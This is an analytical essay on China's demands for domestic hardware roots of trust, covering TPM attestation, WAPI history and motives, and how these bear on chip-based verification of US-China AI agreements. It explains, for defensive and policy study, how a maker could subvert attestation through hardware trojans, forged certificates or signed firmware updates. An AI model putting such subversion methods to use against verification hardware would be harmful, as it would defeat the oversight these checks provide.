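# Why China demands its own roots of trust: security, industrial policy or state access, and what each motive implies for AI verification talks

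## What a root of trust is and why its maker matters

Since 2003 the Chinese government has pressed for the parts used to check a computer's integrity to be Chinese, including the chips, the secret keys stored in them and the algorithms they run. Its demands have covered wireless equipment, bank computers, office printers and AI chips, and foreign governments and companies have resisted most of them. China may be defending itself against foreign spying and sabotage, winning markets for Chinese firms, or keeping systems on its territory open to its own authorities. The motive matters because some proposals for verifying an AI agreement between China and the United States rely on chips that report what they are running, and each government would then depend on hardware whose maker it may not trust.

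A root of trust is the part of a computer that all the other security checks rely on without checking it, usually a small chip or circuit that holds a secret key. Most office computers and servers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), built to the specification of the Trusted Computing Group, an international industry body that US firms founded. China has its own counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which runs Chinese state-approved algorithms. Since 2014, the US Department of Defense has directed its offices to buy computers with a TPM, according to *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), a guide from the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency. The guide lists five common makers, none of them a mainland Chinese company: Nuvoton, STMicroelectronics and Infineon, which make separate TPM chips, and AMD and Intel, which build the function into larger processors.

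### How a machine proves what it is running

A computer starts in stages. Firmware, the software stored on the circuit board, runs first and starts a boot loader; the loader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Malicious code that gets in early can control what every later stage sees, so a virus scanner that starts at the end may find nothing wrong. Measured start-up is the usual remedy. Before handing over control, each stage computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters a single bit. As Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe the procedure, the stage sends this fingerprint to the TPM, which merges it into one of 24 registers by the rule

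new value = h(old value ‖ fingerprint)

where h is the hash function and ‖ means that the two numbers stand end to end. Software cannot write to a register directly. It can only add to it in this way, so a malicious stage cannot go back and erase the record of its own arrival.

No earlier code in the chain can check the code that takes the first measurement. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide for routers and similar equipment, states plainly that one has to assume the first measurement is correct, and that if it is not, none of the later measurements can be relied on.

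A register value is of little use to a remote verifier unless the TPM signs it with a key. Each TPM carries a unique endorsement key, whose private half never leaves the chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the key, a signed statement that it belongs to a genuine TPM. The endorsement key cannot sign reports itself, as *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, explains, so the chip generates a separate attestation key to sign them. The verifier must then establish that both keys sit in the same chip, which it can do by encrypting a secret that only the holder of the endorsement key can read. Fedorkow and colleagues prefer a simpler arrangement for network equipment, in which the maker certifies the attestation key directly, under the device's serial number. The signed report is called a quote, and the whole process is called attestation.

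Suppose a bank wants proof that a rented server in another city is running the software it approved. Real fingerprints are typically 256 bits long, but in this example the firmware's is 12, the loader's is 35 and the kernel's is 80. To merge each fingerprint into the register, the TPM multiplies the register by 7, adds the fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0 and moves to 12, then to 19 (84 + 35 = 119), then to 13 (133 + 80 = 213). The bank sends the server a random number, say 5821, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The TPM signs 13 and 5821 together, and the server returns the signature, the certificates and a log listing 12, 35 and 80.

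The bank already has a copy of the maker's root key. It traces the certificate to that key, then uses the certified key to check the signature. Next, it checks for its own number, 5821. It replays the log, gets 13, and compares the three fingerprints with those of the software it expects. Under Fedorkow and colleagues' rules, failing any of these checks is reason not to trust the device.

If an intruder replaces the loader with one whose fingerprint is 36, the firmware records 36 before the new loader runs, and the register goes to 20 instead of 19. An honest measurement of the kernel then leaves it at 20 instead of 13. But the false loader is what measures the kernel, so it can submit 73 in place of 80, which brings the register back to 13 (140 + 73 = 213), and then write a log showing the expected 12, 35 and 80. This fraud works under the toy rule. The real scheme depends on using a sound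 cryptographic hash, for which nobody knows how to find the equivalent of 73.

Lacko and Švenda traced start-up on Linux systems released between 2020 and 2025 and found no common pattern in what the systems measured. Some measurements were inconsistent enough to make remote attestation unreliable. According to the NSA, few vendors publish the fingerprints an auditor would need for comparison. Even a perfect report only identifies the software, so it will confirm that the approved kernel is running even if that kernel has a vulnerability.

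### Where a maker could cheat

Most of the bank's checks are arithmetic that it can do itself. It can also confirm that the maker signed the certificate, but not that the maker was honest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on how AMD's server chips protect a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company that hosts it, lists what the customer must still believe: that the silicon has no backdoor, that AMD keeps its root keys safe and serves authentic certificates, that AMD's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that the algorithms are sound. According to the primer, the design replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". A government that can compel or infiltrate that party gains its control over the circuit, the key and its certificate, the firmware updates and the algorithm.

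A chip can be compromised by a few extra or altered gates that stay inactive until triggered, and these are hard to find. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, examined electron-microscope images of four chips from successive manufacturing generations. In every chip, they found building blocks that looked alike but had different logical functions. They used such pairs to construct a backdoor in an open-source processor core that raises an attacker's privileges and would not show in images of that kind. The imaging also destroys the chip, so a clean sample is only indirect evidence about the chips still in use. Their result holds for that set of images; more expensive methods might distinguish some of the lookalikes, and a careful designer can avoid using them. But their attacker alters an honest design during manufacturing, so inspectors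 still have a trustworthy design to compare the chip against. They lose that reference if the designer is the attacker. Automated screening of designs is of limited help. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, inserted trojan-like patterns into designs of commercial size, and the machine-learning detectors they tried missed them.

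The maker can cheat with the certificate without changing the circuit. It certifies a key held in an ordinary program, which signs "13" whatever the machine is running. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, a spy agency and a manufacturer acting together could issue valid attestations this way, and nothing in the protocol would prevent it. The survey adds that this would let a false machine join a network but would not by itself give access to a genuine machine that is already running. Attestations can also be forged with stolen secrets. Asad and colleagues report that researchers attacked an early generation of the AMD chips, extracted the secret from which the signing keys are derived, and could then forge reports. Some makers also check reports for customers, as Intel does through its Trust Authority service. Fedorkow and colleagues allow owners to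 install their own keys, in a secure location and after physical inspection if they like. This partly protects a wary buyer, who no longer depends on the maker for the certificate but still depends on it for the circuit.

A chip's maker can change how the chip behaves after delivery by updating its firmware. The chip accepts an update if the maker's signature checks out, so a device that passed every laboratory test can behave differently a year later. Google researchers showed how much such an update can do by forging a signature that AMD processors accepted. Their update made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. Any secret key that software drew from that instruction alone would have been easy to guess. The flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a complete fix requires new firmware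 from each computer's manufacturer, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). A maker can sign such an update without forging anything, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a chip designer's authority to sign updates as a problem for any AI treaty that relies on the designer's hardware. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China made a similar charge against Intel, alleging that the Management Engine, a controller inside Intel's chips, works as a backdoor for remote access. Geopolitechs reported this as an accusation, and it remains unproven.

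All of this depends on the choice of algorithm. AMD's signature check failed because the company had used a function meant for authenticating messages as though it were a hash, with an example key printed in public documentation, TechSpot reported. AMD did this by mistake, but a government with influence over the choice of algorithm could arrange something similar on purpose if it knew of a weakness that others had not found. Algorithms also become less secure over time. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against the older TPM 1.2 because it relies on SHA-1, a hash for which researchers can now produce two files with the same fingerprint. An implant engineered to match a legitimate file's fingerprint would pass the bank's check. To reduce the danger, the Trusted Computing Group backs published, peer-reviewed algorithms, and it holds that closed standards harm security everywhere.

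The value of each point depends on who holds it. The entries below are inferences from the mechanism, not a record of anyone's conduct.

| Point of control | Foreign spy service | Domestic firm | Domestic police force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | An entrance that no software update can remove | Chip sales, patents and design experience | The same entrance in every machine on sale |
| Key and certificate | Impostor machines that pass as genuine | A say in which products count as genuine, and a fee for it | An identity for each machine, and the power to withdraw its certificate |
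| Firmware updates | A change or a shutdown after the machine has passed inspection | Maintenance income and customers who find it hard to leave | A tailored update for one suspect's computer |
| Algorithm | Forged signatures or readable data, if it knows of a hidden weakness | A head start while foreign rivals redesign their products | The same weakness, and an approval process that brings makers to the state |

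Spies and police want much the same things from a root of trust, and both need one that gives false reports or can be made to, while a firm profits from one that reports accurately. A state that takes control of a root of trust also denies that control to foreign spies, so a single rule can serve security, industrial policy and state access at once, whatever its drafters intended.

The police gain more from a root of trust that can block software than from one that only records what runs. The TPM, which the NSA calls "an observer by design", relies on another component to act on what it observes. openEuler's *Trusted Computing*, part of the documentation for an operating system that began at Huawei, describes a scheme in which the machine runs only software on an approved list. A company would use such a list to stop malware, but an authority that controlled the list could also use it to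 block an encrypted messenger.

### What "indigenous" can mean

Chinese officials who ask for "indigenous" or "secure and controllable" technology may mean any of five things, and a product can satisfy one of them while failing the rest. The first is Chinese algorithms. The current TCM standard, the State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing* (2023), refers to SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption, all of which a foreign firm could build into a chip. The second is Chinese control of the keys, which means that a Chinese body generates or certifies them, even if the chip comes from abroad. The third is Chinese design, which means that Chinese engineers drew up the design and can account for it, though they may have licensed parts of it and may send the layout to a foreign factory. The fourth is Chinese ownership of the company that sells the product, which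 might be reselling a foreign design. The fifth is Chinese manufacture, which puts the factory under Chinese supervision and bears most directly on the kind of tampering that Dorschel and colleagues study. Some of these demands are much harder for foreign firms to meet than others. An American supplier can meet a demand for Chinese algorithms by redesigning its chip, and a demand for Chinese-held keys by giving up some control, but it can't meet a demand for Chinese ownership without ceasing to be American.

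None of the five removes the need to trust a maker. Under the Chinese standard, the manufacturer generates the endorsement key, "a trusted party" signs its certificate, and the producer guarantees that the first code to run is correct. The TPM has the same structure. A Chinese root of trust changes which country's courts, police and intelligence services can pressure the producer.

### The Chinese agencies

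The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and network security, and it conducts the cybersecurity reviews that can force a product out of sensitive networks. Trivium China, a consultancy, regards those reviews as a means of political pressure and cites their use against the ride-hailing company Didi and the American memory-chip maker Micron (*Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel*, 2024). The State Cryptographic Administration oversees commercial encryption and issues the TCM standard. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, runs the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which grades computer systems from one to five by sensitivity and applies stricter product rules at the higher grades. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both regulates and promotes telecoms and electronics manufacturing.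 The standards committee TC260 drafts the national cybersecurity standards that turn broad legal phrases into technical requirements.

An agency's sponsorship of a rule is weak evidence of the rule's purpose. The police ministry is responsible for both protecting networks from intruders and investigating the people who use them, and a rule that puts Chinese keys in Chinese servers could help with either.

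## Three explanations and the concessions each predicts

It is hard to tell a rule's purpose from the agency behind it, so outsiders have to infer the purpose from when the demand arose, whom it covered, and what China gave up when foreigners objected. Researchers who have tried this disagree, partly because they studied different rules.

### Defence against foreign interference

The security explanation starts from China's dependence on foreign chips. In 2015 China accounted for 57% of the world's semiconductor consumption, and Chinese-made chips met only 9% of that demand, according to a 2017 paper by Daniel Ikenson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. More than half of the imported chips came from the United States. A government in that position would have reason to want its own root of trust even if it had no chip industry to promote and no wish to read its citizens' messages.

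Chinese officials cite security as their reason, and some foreign researchers believe they mean it. Ernst (2011), in *Toward Greater Pragmatism*, describes a group from the defence industry and top planning bodies that fears attacks on China's information networks. Its members assume that protecting the networks requires control over standards and a strong domestic security industry. Ernst quotes a vice-minister who warned in 2006 of "attack, sabotage, and terrorism by hostile forces". That was seven years before Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US surveillance, so officials did not invent the fear as an excuse after his disclosures. Laskai and Segal (2019), in *The Encryption Debate in China*, also say Chinese leaders have "real concerns" about depending on foreign suppliers.

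Chinese officials may also fear that the United States will stop selling them chips. *Seizing Core Technologies* (Segal, 2019) reports that Chinese analysts and policymakers see American investment limits, export controls and measures against the telecoms company Huawei as a strategy of containment. This fear calls for a different remedy, because laboratory tests can give a buyer some assurance that nobody has tampered with a chip but can't guarantee future deliveries.

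### Markets for Chinese firms

*China's long game in techno-nationalism* (Ahmed and Weber, 2018) makes the fullest case that industrial policy is the main motive. It compares four episodes: the encryption rules of 1999, the wireless standard WAPI, the Green Dam filtering software of 2009 and the cybersecurity law that China began drafting in 2014. Each time, the government proposed a sweeping, vague rule in the name of national security. It suspended the rule when foreign companies and governments protested, but did not withdraw it, and enforced parts of a modified version after attention had moved elsewhere. Ahmed and Weber conclude that the main purpose was to make Chinese technology firms more competitive, with security a secondary aim.

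The scope of China's 1999 encryption rules is some evidence against the security explanation, but less than it first appears. According to Laskai and Segal, the rules governed encryption in commerce and left out government ministries, which is an odd place to start for a government worried mainly about spies. But they also note that separate systems and suppliers handle encryption for the military and the Communist Party, and that little about them is public. The most sensitive users may already have had stricter rules.

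Better evidence comes from a 2004 study by China's standards administration, which Ernst quotes. It recommended using technical standards as barriers, to "relieve the adverse impact of foreign products on the China market". Officials do not often state a protectionist aim so openly. But another of the study's goals was to reduce advanced countries' control over China in high technology, which could be a security aim, a commercial one or both.

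Ikenson sees protectionism on both sides. He argues that China used security laws to frustrate foreign suppliers while subsidising its own chip industry, and that the United States shut out Huawei without publishing evidence that its equipment was more dangerous than anyone else's. He infers American motives largely from the lack of published evidence, though he acknowledges that some evidence is classified. Governments rarely publish what their spies have found, so not publishing it is weak evidence of a commercial motive, for Beijing as much as for Washington.

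In *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a report for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Breznitz and Murphree (2013) agree that China uses standards as a protectionist tool but find that protectionism is not the main focus of its standards work. They conducted more than sixty interviews in 2012 with officials, companies and academics. China's home-grown standards had seldom shut foreigners out or earned much money, and some relied largely on foreign technology. According to their shorter brief, *Technology Standards in China* (2013), the leading Chinese developer of China's third-generation mobile phone standard held 9% of its patents, while Nokia, Ericsson and Siemens together held 66%.

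Chinese firms gained more by using such standards to bargain for lower licence fees. These fees could make up over half the wholesale price of a DVD player, and foreign patent owners cut their rates when a Chinese alternative appeared. Cheaper licences are also a goal of industrial policy, so Breznitz and Murphree's finding modifies the industrial policy explanation more than it refutes it. A government that wants lower fees can drop its standard once they fall, whereas one that wants a protected market will keep it.

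It is uncertain how much of this applies to roots of trust. *Shaking Grounds*, a working draft by Breznitz and Murphree, lists the TCM among about a dozen areas in which China developed its own standard, but it also reports that committees for security standards are often closed even to Chinese companies. Breznitz and Murphree found a clear mandate for Chinese technology with no foreign participation only in the case of WAPI, which they consider unrepresentative of Chinese standards work. Their finding is mostly about phones and video players, and it fits worst in the cases closest to the TCM.

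### Access for the Chinese state

China's Encryption Law, in force since January 2020, surprised foreign companies by allowing them to sell commercial encryption products in China for the first time and removing many testing and inspection requirements. Laskai and Segal (2021), in an update to *The Encryption Debate in China*, attribute this to a judgement in Beijing that shutting foreigners out no longer helped the industry. They describe the condition attached as "the government must have the key". The Encryption Law does not explicitly require decryption, but the Cybersecurity Law already obliged internet companies to hand over data on request. The best argument for the state-access explanation is that China gave up some protection for its firms but kept the authorities' access to data.

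Chang (2014) argues in *Warring State* that the aim of keeping the Communist Party in power drives many aspects of China's cybersecurity strategy. That aim could explain why the state wants such access. On this view, China objects to a foreign root of trust because its maker might refuse a request from the Chinese police, whether or not a foreign spy can use it.

State access to data does not require Chinese hardware. Apple's phones remained American in design and brand, but in 2018 the company moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to a Chinese provider, and it later said it would move their encryption keys to China too. Laskai and Segal expected the move to make it easier to give data to the authorities.

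Most of this evidence concerns keys that unlock messages and files. An attestation key unlocks neither, although the same chip may also protect the key to an encrypted disk. Police interest in keys that unlock data is well documented, but a claim that police also want attestation keys would need separate evidence.

### Whether security demands are negotiable

Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama (2017), in *China’s Technology Protectionism and Its Non-negotiable Rationales*, argue that the motive behind a restriction determines whether China will bargain over it. Writing for ECIPE, a trade-policy institute in Brussels, they counted 76 Chinese measures that restricted digital trade, 54 of them introduced after 2007 and 27 in the latest three years. The count includes tariffs, tax breaks and website blocking as well as security rules. It shows how fast restrictions multiplied, but it does not establish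 that motives determine what China will negotiate.

They argue that commercial protection can end once domestic firms are strong enough. In 2015, with Alibaba and JD.com well established, China allowed foreigners to own online retailers outright. Measures for public order are harder to change. By their account, no foreign online service had ever regained access after being blocked. They also expect little change in security measures, because a different part of the government handles security and more trade does not remove the threat.

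The argument that China's demand is non-negotiable is persuasive when applied to trade offers. If Chinese officials believe that an American chip contains a backdoor, a lower tariff on Chinese steel does not address that concern. But the argument depends on the other side having only trade concessions to offer. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama drop that assumption near the end of their paper, where they say that security concerns might yield to actions that build trust, or to the prospect of an outcome that leaves China less secure.

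Specific changes to a root of trust could address China's security fears. If China fears impostor machines, a Chinese body could generate the keys and issue the certificates. If it fears a hostile firmware update, the chip could require a Chinese signature as well as the maker's. Joint design would let Chinese engineers compare finished chips with a layout they had helped draw. A government that cared only about spying might accept all of these measures from an American company and still refuse a much larger trade concession.

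Inspection of Huawei equipment satisfied a wary British government for years, but only while the product stayed roughly the same. Ikenson recounts that Huawei and British Telecom set up a centre to test Huawei components before they entered the national network, and that an independent audit in 2015 found no evidence that the equipment threatened national security. But Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after US sanctions disrupted the company's chip supply and left British officials less confident that they could vouch for future products.

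Inspectors may also miss a backdoor the designer planted, so Chinese officials could sincerely fear espionage and still reject an American offer of inspection. They would have less reason to reject Chinese-held keys, which address a narrower problem and do not depend on finding a backdoor.

China's conduct also fits the ECIPE argument less neatly than the paper's title implies. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama write that restrictions on security grounds are "never put up for negotiation" in trade talks, and they class the requirement to use ZUC, a Chinese cipher, as a security measure. The cryptography regulator mandated ZUC for fourth-generation mobile equipment in 2011. After foreign objections, China agreed at a 2013 trade meeting with the United States not to make ZUC a condition of selling in its market, according to Laskai and Segal. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese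 negotiators, in talks to end the trade war, floated a narrower definition of the "critical information infrastructure" subject to security review. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama add that suppliers often still had to use ZUC in practice, so China may have conceded less than it promised.

The motive for a rule has to be established from evidence other than whether China conceded it. If an analyst calls a rule commercial because China gave it up, or a security rule because China kept it, the theory can never be wrong. A defender could reply that China gave way on ZUC because it was really a commercial project, which may be true but would need separate evidence.

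Commercial aims can also be hard to change. In early 2011 President Hu Jintao promised to retract a policy that favoured products with Chinese intellectual property in government purchasing. American companies confirmed some progress but expected China to pursue the same aim under another name. Segal, quoted by Ikenson, had already warned of "a game of Whac-A-Mole". Retaliation may also miss the firms that benefit from protection, because it falls on China's exporters and those firms may sell almost nothing abroad. In 2017 Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama named semiconductors as an industry where this is the case, which is a problem for their own theory because roots of trust are semiconductors.

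### Predictions

It is more useful to assume that each motive makes China rigid about one thing and fairly flexible about the rest. The predictions below are inferred from that assumption, and they simplify by treating the government as having only one motive.

| Question | Security | Industrial policy | State access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should demands arise? | After evidence of foreign spying or sabotage, or a new threat to supply | When a Chinese product is ready to sell, or foreign licence fees become a burden | When new technology puts data or users beyond the authorities' reach |
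| How widely should they apply? | To military, government and critical networks first | Wherever sales are large, including consumer goods | Wherever people communicate or store data, whoever made the equipment |
| Which meaning of "indigenous" should China defend hardest? | Chinese keys and design; Chinese manufacture if it fears a cut-off | Chinese ownership, and design that yields patents and skills | Chinese control of the keys |
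| Should inspection satisfy? | Yes, if it could find the tampering that China fears | No, because the foreign firm still makes the sale | No, unless it brings continuing access |
| Should trade pressure work? | Seldom, without a technical safeguard | Often, if influential Chinese firms bear the cost, though the demand may return | Seldom |

Suppose a Chinese company and an American company each sell a server under their own brand, and both servers contain the same American root-of-trust chip. A rule that admits only the Chinese-branded server does nothing about a backdoor in the chip, but it does move sales to a Chinese firm. Industrial policy explains such a rule far better than security does.

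The security and state-access explanations predict different reactions to a Chinese-designed device that only its owner can unlock. Officials concerned only with foreign spies should welcome it because it protects Chinese users from the National Security Agency, while officials who want access should object. Laskai and Segal reported in 2019 that no major Chinese app used end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the service provider from reading messages. This is easier to explain if the authorities want to read those messages.

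### Evidence that fits every explanation

Much of the available evidence is less helpful. Chinese officials usually say that their demands protect national security, but they would have reason to say so whatever their motive. Ikenson explains that international trade rules contain an exception for national security, which governments long treated as a matter for each country to judge. A government that admitted to protecting its chipmakers would lose that defence.

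The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move an observer between two explanations. It compares how probable the evidence would be under each:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true

The observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, even if the evidence looks striking.

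In a hypothetical case, an analyst considers industrial policy and security equally likely to be the main motive behind a rule, so the odds are 1 to 1. A foreign chip then passes an inspection thorough enough to find the tampering that officials say they fear, but the regulator excludes it. The analyst judges that this would happen 60% of the time if the main motive were industrial policy and 20% of the time if it were security. The exclusion is therefore three times as likely under industrial policy, so the odds move to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that industrial policy is the main motive.

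The regulator now announces that it excluded the chip to protect national security. The analyst would have given that announcement a 90% chance if the motive were industrial policy and a 95% chance if it were security. Multiplying the earlier odds of 3 to 1 in favor of industrial policy by 90/95 lowers them to about 2.84 to 1, so the probability of industrial policy falls from 75% to 74%. If ten newspapers repeat the announcement, the analyst should not adjust the odds again for each report, because they all come from the same statement.

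The same test weakens Ahmed and Weber's case. They describe China demanding a lot, retreating and later bringing back part of the rule. That sequence fits a government that wants markets, but it also fits one that feared spies and backed down only because it still needed foreign chips. Ernst found a similar pattern in Chinese innovation policy, with officials relaxing some contested requirements and leaving others ambiguous. Vague wording is useful to security reviewers, industrial planners and police alike, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

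Timing is only slightly better evidence of motive. Demands that follow a spying scandal fit the security explanation, but a scandal also gives domestic firms a good moment to lobby. In the Hoover Institution essay *China, Encryption Policy, and International Influence*, Segal writes that Snowden's disclosures renewed Chinese efforts to use cybersecurity rules as a "catalyst for industrial policy". Failed trade pressure can also mislead. A Council on Foreign Relations article attributes China's retreat over WAPI to joint public pressure from companies and several governments, including threats of a boycott and a trade case. A milder complaint might fail whatever China's motive, so its failure would reveal little about that motive.

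### Different agencies, different motives

Segal's work supports parts of all three explanations, and he treats the motives as mixed. He and Laskai also write that economic aims often overrode security in the early rules, and that fear of foreign suppliers mattered more after the MLPS appeared in 2007 and again after the Snowden disclosures. There may never have been a single motive behind the twenty years of demands.

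The mixture of motives also varies within the government at any one time. Ernst distinguishes four groups with conflicting interests. Large exporters such as Huawei and Lenovo want China to follow international standards because they sell abroad. Research institutes and state-owned companies in favoured industries want domestic technology and lower licence fees. Makers of unlicensed copies want weak patent law. The defence industry and central planners want control over information security. China's position on a given rule may depend on which group prevailed.

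Breznitz and Murphree give an example from digital video. A research centre tied to the information-industry ministry developed a Chinese standard called AVS, which cost about 12 cents a device, against $2.50 for the older international standard. The broadcasting regulator then announced that China would also use the newer international standard, which made AVS less likely to succeed at home. Breznitz and Murphree say the regulator wanted to protect its own authority over media. A foreign company might have mistaken the decision for a Chinese concession to open markets.

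A concession by one Chinese agency gives a foreign negotiator only limited evidence of what the others will accept. Officials responsible for industry may drop a wireless standard to avoid a trade dispute while the police ministry and the State Cryptographic Administration keep their own requirements. The cryptographic administration answers to both the Communist Party's General Office and the State Council, China's cabinet, so a trade official may offer to relax an encryption rule that another part of the state controls.

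## The wireless encryption standard WAPI, 2003 to 2009

The first large dispute over a compulsory Chinese security technology concerned WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). This standard governs how a laptop or phone connects to a wireless access point, which links it to the wider network. The Chinese government attached conditions to WAPI similar to those for roots of trust, although WAPI is not strictly a root of trust itself. The conditions included a Chinese algorithm and Chinese control over who could build WAPI into a product, so the dispute is an early test of the three proposed motives.

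### The flaw in early Wi-Fi

Chinese officials cited a real weakness in Wi-Fi, the family of wireless standards developed by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States. From 1999, Wi-Fi relied on an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). All users of a WEP network shared one key, which was only 40 bits long in the basic version, according to *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), a history of the dispute that draws on interviews with Chinese officials and telecoms companies. An eavesdropper who recorded enough traffic could work out the key. *An International Mobile Security Standard Dispute*, by Chan, Lee and Oh, explains that a busy office network supplied that traffic quickly.

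Foreign engineers were slow to repair WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption scheme. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade body, announced a stopgap called WPA in October 2002, and the IEEE didn't ratify the full replacement, 802.11i, until June 2004. China's Ministry of Information Industry had published a plan for its own wireless standards in June 2001 and set up a drafting group two months later, with Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder among its members. Security concerns alone could reasonably have led a government to start such a project.

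WAPI changed only the security part of Wi-Fi. A central server vouches for the device and the access point to each other, and a cipher then called SMS4 encrypts the traffic between them. Gao rates WAPI above WEP, WPA and even the cipher in 802.11i because it uses elliptic-curve cryptography, but WAPI uses this only to check identities. It encrypts traffic with an ordinary shared-key cipher, as 802.11i does. In *China's WAPI Policy*, a 2005 legal analysis, Cromer considers it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi. Foreign engineers could not settle the matter at the time because they could not see the cipher.

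### A secret cipher and a short list of licensees

China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. On 26 November, two government agencies decreed that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless equipment in China unless it complied with the standard. Foreign companies asked for more time, and the agencies moved the deadline to 1 June 2004.

Foreign companies could not build WAPI into their chips on their own, because Chinese officials had classed the technology as a "state secret", according to eWeek's *Wireless Security Tops U.S.-China Trade Talks*. They had to reach a manufacturing agreement with one of the Chinese companies that held the algorithm. Gao counts 11 of these companies, while Chan and colleagues count 24. Some of them competed with the foreign firms that needed their help, and they had no obligation to license the technology. Foreign suppliers expected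 high fees and feared having to hand over their own product specifications.

According to Consortium Standards Bulletin (2004), international businesses immediately pointed out that China had less drastic remedies if the problem was WEP. Three days before the decree, an IEEE official had written to the Chinese authorities, acknowledging that Wi-Fi security needed improvement and offering to incorporate WAPI into 802.11i. Three days was too short to consider the offer, but China did not accept it during the six-month extension either. Cromer proposes another remedy, in which the government would have licensed the cipher to any company on equal terms. Either remedy would have strengthened the encryption without making foreign suppliers depend on their rivals. The licensing scheme China adopted is the best evidence of an industrial motive, since it did nothing to protect the radio signal.

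Bureaucratic habit may partly explain the scheme. Chinese officials reportedly based the secrecy on the 1999 encryption rules, which allowed only selected Chinese companies to receive the algorithm. According to a cable from US Embassy Beijing (2008), a Chinese certification official told an American negotiator that the same regulator was behind both the 1999 rules and the WAPI rules. The regulator could have applied its usual procedure to WAPI without any plan to enrich Lenovo or Huawei. But that leaves the motive for the 1999 rules unexplained, and Laskai and Segal found that economic aims often overrode security in those early rules.

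### The suspension of April 2004

Foreign chipmakers threatened to leave the market. In January 2004 the chief executive of Broadcom, then the largest maker of wireless chips, said the company might not comply because compliance could expose its intellectual property. In March Intel announced that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. A Chinese ministry official confirmed that the Chinese side had asked for royalties that Intel would not accept, so the two sides were also arguing about price.

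On 3 March, US cabinet members Colin Powell, Donald Evans and Robert Zoellick protested in a joint letter to two Chinese vice-premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), an industry lobbyist's presentation, reproduces an extract in which they wrote that no other government required ordinary consumer products to use a particular form of encryption. They added that the rule would burden Chinese suppliers as well as foreign ones, and that compulsory technology transfer appeared to breach China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Vice-President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April.

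Vice-Premier Wu Yi announced the retreat on 21 April, at a regular trade meeting between the two governments. According to a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2004), China committed to suspend WAPI indefinitely as a mandatory standard, revise it in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies. It did not promise to abandon the technology or to stop government offices from preferring it. The next day, the Chinese drafting group announced that WAPI would go ahead in a new way.

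What China received in return is less clear. Gao writes that the United States promised to ease some export restrictions and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the WTO. The American fact sheet lists neither promise, though it refers readers to the Commerce Department for results on export controls. According to *The Global Knock-on Effects of China's Home-Grown Standards Preferences*, a Chinese official told Updegrove that it helped that the Americans agreed to a photograph of President Bush with the senior official responsible for China's standards policy.

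China also had little to lose by dropping the mandate, because it had nothing to replace Wi-Fi with. By April 2004 only Founder had obtained certification for WAPI products. Two ministry officials said its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to produce. If China had enforced the June deadline and the foreign suppliers had carried out their threats, Chinese computer makers would have lost the chips they put in their laptops.

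At the same talks, China refused to give way on a tax rebate for domestic chipmakers, which cut their value-added tax from 17% to no more than 6%. The analyst Duncan Clark said in IT World Canada's *Despite shelving WAPI, China stands firm on chip tax* that the Chinese had "more to gain" from the tax than from WAPI. The two governments settled the tax dispute later, after the United States took the first step towards a WTO case. But in April, China gave up the measure it had justified on security grounds and kept the plainly commercial one. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama's theory would predict the opposite, because it holds that security demands are the hardest to negotiate.

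### The 2006 vote and the publication of the cipher

China next tried to have WAPI accepted abroad, applying to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in July 2004. The United States denied visas to three of the five Chinese representatives due to attend a meeting in Florida that November. When the organisers of a second meeting, in Frankfurt, took WAPI off the agenda, the Chinese delegation walked out.

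ISO eventually held parallel votes on WAPI and 802.11i, which closed on 7 March 2006. WAPI lost by 17 votes to 8, and 802.11i won by 24 to 3, IT World Canada reported. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its algorithm, so they could not rule out a backdoor. WAPI's supporters had also declined to give working devices to non-Chinese companies. The objecting members distrusted a technology they could not inspect, much as a Chinese official assessing an American chip would.

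Technical merit was not the only factor in the vote. Some members complained of heavy lobbying during the ballot, according to InformationWeek, and New Zealand's standards body thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to the international standard. China appealed against the result and continued to reject 802.11i. *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), a paper by the China National Body, gave the rival standard's "security loopholes and structural weaknesses" as the reason but did not describe any. The argument from WEP had been strong in 2001, but by 2008 it was four years out of date because 802.11i had replaced WEP.

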